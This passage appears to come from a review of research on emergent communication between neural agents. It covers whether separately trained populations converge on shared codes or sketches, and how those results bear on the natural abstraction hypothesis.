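Toquebiau and colleagues also stopped training when the populations reached 95 percent success. Conventionality was then 74 percent among agents that took both roles and imitated one another, compared with 16 percent among agents with fixed roles. The first population reached 95 percent success after about 500,000 rounds and the second after about 20 million.

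Taking both roles seems to account for most of the difference in conventionality. Imitation raised conventionality by only about five percentage points when roles were fixed, and agents that took both roles reached 68.4 percent without imitation. The agents' design probably helped too. They used the same networks for speaking and listening, so learning to understand a word also made an agent more likely to use it.

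With fixed roles, speakers never hear one another, and listeners can learn several vocabularies at once. Speakers in this setup diverge more when they have more symbols. Conventionality was about 81 percent with ten symbols and 6 percent with 500. Having only ten symbols forced speakers to share words, but ten were too few for the task.

When agents took both roles, larger populations were no more conventional than smaller ones. The following results come from ManyNames, a set of everyday photographs, with about 100,000 rounds per agent.

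| Agents | Total rounds | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% |

The method can therefore establish one code among a thousand agents, but population size had almost no effect on agreement in the experiment.

Toquebiau and colleagues also tested how quickly a newcomer learned to understand an existing population. They trained populations of 100 agents on scenes of three colours, using different weights for the imitation loss, then added a new listener. The listener needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95 percent success when the population had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 at the highest weight. More conventional languages were easier to learn, but they also had fewer words, which would make learning easier even without more agreement among speakers.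 As with Mahaut and colleagues' newcomers, ease of learning does not show that a stranger would understand the language at first contact.

Toquebiau and colleagues ran each main experiment ten times but never compared the codes from different runs. They report averages, such as the number of symbols in regular use on CelebA, which stayed between 31 and 35 once the vocabulary was large enough. Populations may consistently need about the same number of words, but two systems with the same number of words can still draw the boundaries between meanings in different places, as happens with colour words.

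In one population, symbol 71 tended to go with smiling, young and blond people, and symbol 93 with older, grey-haired men. Comparing the saved messages from two runs on the same photographs would show whether another population had symbols for the same groups. The agents never see the labels for age or hair colour, but they all share a pretrained vision network, which could explain part of any agreement between populations.

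### What more agents can add

In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) compared separate populations of people playing an online "Grouping Game", in which they worked out categories for a continuous range of ambiguous stimuli. Category systems varied widely from one person working alone to another and from one small group to another, while separate large populations consistently arrived at similar ones.

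Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the result to critical mass, the point at which enough people use a category for the rest to adopt it. A simpler model also shows why size might matter. Each member independently prefers one of two groupings, with a 60 percent chance of preferring the first, and the population adopts the majority's choice.

| Members in each population | Chance that a population adopts the first grouping | Chance that two populations agree |
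|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

In a large population, individual accidents tend to cancel out, so a slight preference that all members share almost always decides the outcome. If members have no shared preference and each of the two groupings is equally likely, two populations agree half the time, whatever their size.

People come to such an experiment with similar eyesight and years of experience with language, either of which could easily be the source of the preference. Artificial agents have no similar reason to prefer one word over another when the symbols are interchangeable, although their perception might still favour some partitions over others. An experimenter who wants separate populations to choose the same signals needs signals that are not interchangeable.

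### Sketches as messages

A sketch could meet this condition because it can be an iconic signal, one that resembles what it stands for. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Jooyeon Kim tested whether groups of sketching agents that had trained apart could understand each other:

1. The sender looks at a picture and chooses the two endpoints of each of 20 straight lines, which makes 80 numbers in all.
2. A program draws the lines as an image of 64 by 64 pixels.
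3. The receiver sees the drawing and ten candidate pictures, one from each of ten classes, and must choose the one from the sender's class.

The right candidate is a different picture from the one the sender saw. If the sender saw a handwritten 7, the receiver must find another 7. The drawing program passes the receiver's error back to the sender during training, so the sender learns directly how to move its lines.

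Kim trained 16 separate groups at each group size, using either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). In groups of more than one, every agent could play with every other agent. A group of one was a single agent whose sending and receiving networks trained together, much like an ordinary pair. Training stopped when accuracy within a group reached 95 percent for digits or 60 percent for photographs, so that larger groups could not score better with strangers just because they were better at the game.

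Kim calls success between groups *zero-shot mutual intelligibility*. For $M$ groups of $N$ agents, it is

$$\text{ZMI} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N^2}\sum_{g \neq g'}\sum_{n,n'} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{sender } n \text{ of } g,\ \text{receiver } n' \text{ of } g').$$

This is a cross-play score averaged over the members of the groups. Sixteen groups give 240 ordered pairings. For large groups, Kim estimated each pairing's score from a random sample of senders and receivers.

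| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Strangers from groups of one | 0.229 | 0.157 |
| Strangers from the largest groups, mean | 0.898 (256 agents) | 0.460 (64 agents) |
| Strangers from the largest groups, median pairing | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Accuracy within the group when training stopped | 0.95 | 0.60 |

For digits, agents from different groups kept about 15 percent of the advantage over guessing that agents had within their own group when the groups had one member, and about 94 percent when they had 256. For photographs, the figure rose from about 11 to 72 percent. With the largest groups, the mean for digits was well below the median, so a minority of pairings must still have done much worse than the rest.

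In tests of groups with up to 32 agents, the improvement also appeared with 10 or 30 lines, with five candidates, and with higher or lower targets for accuracy within the group. It also appeared with eight groups that drew celebrity faces, although in that game the sender and receiver saw the same photograph. Making the networks more than four times larger without adding partners had no consistent effect.

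### Agreement within and between groups

Kim measured how much two agents' sketches of the same picture differed. As groups grew, sketches became less alike within a group and more alike across groups. In the largest groups, the average difference within a group was much closer to the difference between groups. Receivers' decisions followed the same pattern. Agents could therefore become easier for agents from other groups to understand even as agreement within their own group fell.

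Toquebiau and colleagues' thousand agents agreed closely on their symbols, but another population would probably use the same symbol only 1 percent of the time. How closely a population agrees on its symbols is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders will understand them.

Kim also trained groups in which several senders shared one receiver, or several receivers shared one sender. Scores with strangers rose much more slowly as these groups grew. This may be because everyone else can adapt to the shared agent's habits. When the receiver is shared, for example, the senders only need to learn what it understands. If every agent meets many others, a habit that suits only one partner will often fail with the rest.

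The amount of training needed supports part of this account. A group of 256 agents has 256 times as many possible sender–receiver pairs as a group of 16, but total training grew only roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so agents cannot have learned a separate code for every partner. This is evidence that each group had shared conventions. But a group would need just as little training if its shared code were arbitrary, so only the tests with strangers show that different groups had similar conventions.

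### Whether resemblance explains the result

Kim argues that larger groups settle on sketches that look more like the pictures they depict. For examples of iconic sketches, Kim trained senders without a receiver to make drawings that an image classifier would process in much the same way as the original picture. Larger groups' sketches were more similar to these drawings, both in their pixels and in a compressed description computed by another network. But even the largest groups' sketches still looked highly abstract to the human eye.

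Agents whose sketches differed more from the iconic examples did worse with strangers. The correlation was between −0.50 and −0.74, depending on the dataset and the measure of difference. But each calculation pooled agents from groups of different sizes. Larger groups drew more iconic sketches and did better with strangers, so the two would be correlated even if resemblance didn't help strangers understand. Comparing agents from groups of the same size would be a better test. Better still, an experimenter could reward resemblance in groups of one and see whether strangers then understood the sketches.

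Every experiment in the study uses drawings as messages, with no control that uses arbitrary symbols. The study therefore shows that larger groups help strangers understand sketches, but not that resemblance is the reason. Earlier work with symbols cannot replace the missing control, because Chaabouni and colleagues measured generalisation and ease of learning, and many agents in these symbol studies had fixed roles.

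With fully interchangeable symbols, strangers in such a control would predictably score 0.10 on average, whatever the size of their groups. This would confirm that signals need some shared structure, but resemblance is not the only structure that sketches share. For example, every group uses the same drawing program, and a long line looks long to every receiver.

Two other controls could separate these explanations. One is to scramble the pixels of every sketch in the same fixed way for all groups, which would preserve the information but remove most of the visible resemblance. Receivers would then need networks that do not assume neighbouring pixels are related. The other is to give receivers the sender's 80 numbers as a list instead of a drawing. If strangers from larger groups still understood each other better, resemblance could not be the whole explanation.

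The design of Kim's receivers is another reason to doubt that the sketches work as miniature pictures. The receivers process the sketch and the candidates with separate networks, so nothing makes them compare shapes. A group that drew everything upside down would do just as well if its receivers learned to read upside-down drawings. If the initial weights are not biased toward any orientation, as is usual, training is as likely to produce this code as the upright one. Quarter turns and mirror images bring the number of equally likely versions of any code to eight.

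Groups that relied on the orientation of their sketches should therefore often misunderstand one another. Yet with the largest groups, the median pairing scored 0.974 on digits. The sketches may convey the digit through features that turning and flipping do not change, such as the total length of the lines or how far they spread from the centre, or some detail of the networks or the drawing program may make one orientation more likely. Turning the sketches upside down before an agent from another group sees them would help distinguish these explanations.

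### What the groups had in common

The sketching game with digits or photographs tests agreement on signals much more than on categories. Every round includes one candidate from each of the same ten classes, so any group that does well must separate those classes. With photographs, groups could still divide the images differently, because agents were right only about 60 percent of the time within their own group. One group might confuse cats with dogs, while another confuses cats with frogs. Comparing the groups' mistakes would reveal such differences, which could explain some of the gap between 0.460 and 0.60.

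The groups also shared their network architecture, training images, drawing program and learning method, and differed only in their random seed. Any tendency that these networks acquire regardless of seed would make separate groups more alike, and larger groups could strengthen it just as they strengthen a slight preference. For example, a network might tend to draw longer lines for pictures with more ink in them. Agents from separate groups could learn to rely on that tendency if they shared an architecture, but agents with a different architecture might not have it. Kim changed the dataset and network size between experiments, but did not report a test in which groups with different architectures or training images had to understand each other.

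## What agreement and disagreement say about natural abstractions

Kim's sketching groups may have understood one another because they trained on the same pictures or because their networks learn in similar ways. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, such agreement comes mostly from the world the networks learn about. Wentworth (2021) concludes in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that even networks with very different architectures should form similar concepts if the hypothesis is true.

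It takes four steps to get from this claim to a prediction about invented languages:

1. The world supports certain compact summaries better than others.
2. Learners of many kinds find those summaries.
3. When the learners communicate, their messages express them.
4. Partitions from separate runs therefore match after relabelling.

The argument needs a link between concepts and messages. Wentworth suggests one in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he calls the hypothesis a conceptually nice model for the foundations of language. The argument doesn't need his further claim about human concepts, because two agents could share categories that no person uses.

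### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that bears on the first two steps. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment, and the proof makes three assumptions about them:

- They make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
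- They agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two photographs of the same object, which is an apple, a boot, a candle or a drum. The light and the angle vary independently between the photographs, so they have only the object in common. "Which object it is" therefore mediates between them. It also has a second property, *redundancy*, because either photograph alone reveals the object. A latent variable $\Lambda$ with both properties is a *natural latent*:

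$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

By the theorem, Alice can always calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, both photographs contain it, and Bob's latent must contain it too because his accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Conversely, Bob could use either whole photograph as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she could recover her latent from each photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

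The guarantee holds in only one direction. If, for example, Bob's latent is the object together with the light in the first photograph, it determines Alice's latent, but Alice's does not determine the light. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same categories under different labels. In signaling games, two codes that differ only by a relabelling are related in the same way.

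A natural latent does not always exist. Suppose two boxes are each equally likely to hold an apple or a boot, and their contents match 80 percent of the time. Alice could explain the correlation by the contents of the first box, and Bob by the contents of the second. Both explanations are complete and lead to the same predictions, but the two latents differ 20 percent of the time. These boxes have no exact natural latent, so agents can predict the world equally well with different concepts.

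The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

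### Applying the theorem to signaling games

Agents in a signaling game learn to earn a reward, so two runs may not make the same predictions about anything that doesn't affect the reward. The channel can also be too narrow to carry the natural latent. In the example with two photographs, the object takes 2 bits to name, but a sender with two signals can send only 1 bit, so it has to merge objects. None of the three ways to split the objects into pairs is a natural latent. If Alice knows only that the object is "an apple or a boot", the first photograph still helps her predict the second. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two runs to choose the same split.

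The natural latent also depends on what the agents see. If sender and receiver see the same photograph, they share every pixel, so the natural latent is the entire photograph. A code based on low-level image details then uses shared information, just as a code for "beaver" does. If the receiver sees a different beaver, the concept accounts for much more of what the two views share. Yet the best pairs that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained this way could still communicate about random noise. Evidently, agents may not rely on a concept even when it is the main thing their views share.

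Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for natural latents and use words for them, but would still have to find out which word refers to which latent. Strangers in a signaling game face the same difficulty. Even with a proof that a dictionary exists, they would still have to work out its entries.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence against the hypothesis

A message needs to carry only what the receiver's action requires. Lovering and Pavlick's agents left shape out of their messages because colour and style were nearly always enough to find the target. Another pair might leave out style and mention shape. The two pairs would then partition the objects differently even if both perceived all three attributes the same way. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal activity to find concepts that agents share but never mention.

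Training can also miss the best code, as when a pair settles into partial pooling. When several partitions earn the same reward, runs can end up with different ones by chance. Chauhan and Bera found that relabelling restored little of the understanding between separately trained pairs, which counts against step 4. Their result does not show which earlier step failed, or whether the agents shared categories that a more flexible dictionary could have translated.

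Another reason for caution comes from a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, which describes the natural abstractions of an environment as a specific, discrete set. Highly capable agents need nearly all of them, while narrower or weaker agents use only some. On this view, two small networks that learn different categories may have learned different members of the same set.

This defence could excuse almost any disagreement, but the reply also gives a standard way to falsify the hypothesis, which is to find that systems with different goals and constraints all develop fairly general abilities and still fail to converge. Few agents in signaling games have such general abilities, since most learn a single small task. The reply also predicts that even weaker agents' abstractions should come from a set of discrete options rather than vary along a continuum.

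Researchers could check this with many runs in a world without built-in categories. If the hypothesis is right about that world, the partitions should fall into a few tight clusters. Carlsson and colleagues' colour systems did form clusters, but their method assumed in advance that there would be two to four.

In any case, the partial agreement about colour boundaries may reveal little about the hypothesis. Another reply to the essay points out that cultures have measured length in yards, cubits and stadia, and concludes that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not. By the same reasoning, the similarity between colours could be natural while the boundary between green and blue is as arbitrary as the length of a yard.

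### Agreement between similar learners

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers can merge parts of different neural networks and find human-like concepts inside them. But children have similar brains, and many networks learn from data that people selected or labelled.

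*Abstractions are not Natural* makes this objection in general form. The essay attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the systems that converge, and it names four that they need. Each comes with a way to break the agreement:

- **Senses.** Of two otherwise identical systems, one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue.
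- **Environment.** Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.
- **Constraints.** A program with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for every situation. One that has to be short must group situations together.
- **Goals.** Two agents play on a board of 6 by 6 black and white squares and can change the colour of any square. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other earns points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares inside it.

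In the last case, the essay's author expects the first agent to distinguish top from bottom and the second to distinguish rim from centre. Ten of the 18 squares in each half lie on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. If each agent had two signals for describing a square, their codes would share 0 bits of information, even though both agents see the same board through the same senses.

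The author warns that if defenders add all four similarities as conditions, the hypothesis nearly reduces to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts. Experiments that vary only the seed come close to this situation, so if their runs produce matching partitions, the match could be an example of this trivial version.

The reply about a discrete set accepts only the second of the four conditions, that agents must deal with mostly the same environment. According to the reply, different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they formed concepts of both once their abilities had grown. Agents also don't need the same goals, because natural abstractions are by far the most efficient way to reason correctly. An agent could reason without them, but it might need exponentially more computation or data.

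The reply about units of length also proposes putting both agents on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first agent would learn about the rim as well. This seems right, but it works by making the second agent's goal part of the first agent's environment, so it does not show that two agents that never meet would form the same categories.

Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies of large models in which more powerful models seemed to have more similar internal representations than weaker ones. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. The trend is what we would expect if the reply about a discrete set is right, but more powerful models may also have more similar data and designs, which could explain it too.

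Similarity scores need a baseline too, and in signaling games a shuffled control provides it. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team there re-examined the platonic representation hypothesis because its members kept asking what such scores meant, and that they found a more complex picture.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, takes a position between these two. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because that shape depends on having a spine.

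The essay predicts that learners will converge when they have similar data, pressures and things to do, and when few good solutions exist. Some pressures affect every learner. For example, computation always uses energy, which favours concepts that compress information. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic and solid objects, but would form concepts of chairs or promises only if they studied the Earth or human data.

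Convergence of this kind can be fragile. Image classifiers usually agree with people about apples in ordinary photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The essay cites work by Fort on classifiers that must give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers requires changes that make sense to people, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend partly on an architecture that treats different scales alike.

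Two codes might match perfectly when tested on ordinary objects, even though their boundaries differ for unusual ones.

The author accepts natural latents as one important source of convergence, but thinks shared pressures explain most of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis equally well. One respondent disputes how different the two hypotheses are, arguing that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, and that these are nearly universal. The respondent adds that if agents needed more in common than that, the claim would lose the strength that made it interesting. The respondent also expects agents with different senses to share many concepts.

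In another reply, a commenter argues that natural categories would require a natural space in which to measure similarity, because colours that form a tight cluster in one colour space can be spread out in another. A second commenter answers that measures from information theory avoid this problem because they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. That choice matters for the colour experiments because their neural agents all used coordinates based on human vision.

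Convergence could also depend on the kind of concept. The reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* that discusses units of length also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons but expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own workings, such as "easy to understand". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* disagrees with him but gives about a 10 to 20 percent chance that he is basically right. Signaling games mostly use objects, colours and pictures, where even Yudkowsky might expect some agreement, so success there would not show whether agents also share more abstract concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the same worry about an AI's concept of goodness, which could match ours in most situations but diverge under strong optimisation.

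### What each position predicts

None of these positions includes predictions for signaling games, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations from them. They assume that training works well and that only one factor varies at a time.

| What varies | Natural abstraction hypothesis | *Abstractions are not Natural* | *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | partitions match | partitions can match because the learners are alike | partitions match |
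| Architecture | partitions match if both learners are capable enough | partitions differ if the change affects constraints such as memory | partitions may differ |
| Senses | partitions match if both senses carry the information and the learners are capable | partitions differ | basic physical categories match and others differ |
| Task | agents choose from the same discrete set, with more overlap when tasks are more general | partitions differ | partitions differ unless the tasks are similar |

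All three positions can explain agreement between seeds, the comparison researchers have made most often. Results from the other rows are more useful but can still be ambiguous. When Ohmer and colleagues trained vision networks to favour colour, size or shape, the agents talked mostly about the favoured attribute. This fits the view that agents agree because they are similar learners. But the game rewarded all three attributes about equally, and a defender of natural abstractions could reply that all three are natural abstractions and that perception only determined which one the agents used.

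### An experiment to separate them

*Natural Abstraction* (2023) asks for the simplest setting in which to state the convergence claim formally. A game with four objects is a good starting point for an experiment because the experimenter can list every partition and calculate its reward.

The sender sees an apple, a boot, a candle or a drum in a scene and has two signals to choose from. The receiver must pick the object out of two candidates, both shown on a plain background. The experimenter trains many sender-receiver pairs on each of three versions of the game.

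| Version | Candidates | Scene | Best partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decides | never the apple with the boot, or the candle with the drum | plain | 1 |
| Tied | any two objects | plain | 3 |
| Tied, with structure | any two objects | two of the objects always outdoors, the other two always indoors | 3 |

The first version tests whether training finds the best code. If it does, the partitions will match, but only because the reward requires it. The second version measures the learners' biases when neither the reward nor the scene favours any particular split. For instance, networks of one type might tend to group the two roundest objects.

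The third version is the best test. The light and every part of the background reveal whether the scene is outdoors. If these clues are related only through the setting, the setting is a natural latent. The reward doesn't favor a code based on the setting, since all three ways of splitting the objects into pairs succeed 83 percent of the time. If senders from separate runs still group the objects by setting, the structure of the scenes has led them to do so. The experimenter should also change which objects share a setting from one set of runs to the next. The groupings would change if senders were following the setting, but not if they simply preferred to group round objects together.

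The experimenter then changes one thing about the learners at a time:

- **Seed.** Everything else stays the same.
- **Architecture.** One sender has a convolutional network and the other an attention-based one. Both start from random weights, so that no pretrained vision network supplies human categories.
- **Senses.** One sender sees the scene and the other hears it, with an echo that reveals whether it is indoors.
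- **Task.** In one game the receiver picks out the object, and in another it must travel to it, with rewards that keep the three splits tied.

To score two runs, the experimenter finds the relabelling that best matches their senders and compares the resulting agreement with a shuffled control. If every run chose one of the three splits at random, the average agreement would be 2/3, the same as in the control, so only a higher score is evidence of convergence. Sixty runs make 30 pairs if each run is used once. By chance, about ten of those pairs would share a split, and 20 or more would share one only about once in 5,000 experiments.

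If senders with different architectures and senses all followed the setting, the natural abstraction hypothesis would gain real support. If senders that see the scene agreed with one another but not with those that hear it, the result would favour *Abstractions are not Natural*. If senders agreed across seeds but not across architectures, the result would best fit the convergent version. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because all the senders learn by small adjustments to their weights and might prefer whichever clue is easiest to learn. The experimenter could test this by making the setting harder to detect than some irrelevant feature of the scene.

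A negative result would also need a follow-up. Defenders expect convergence from capable, general learners, so the experimenter should repeat the third version with larger networks that also learn other tasks about the same scenes. If the defenders are right, agreement should rise. It would also help to test whether a simple classifier can predict the setting from each sender's internal activity. If it can in every run, even though the messages group the objects differently, the senders share the concept but do not express it.

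Finally, the experimenter could give two matching senders scenes that are hard to classify as indoors or outdoors, such as a boot in a greenhouse or a candle on a covered porch. Two codes that agree on every ordinary scene may still put that boundary in different places.
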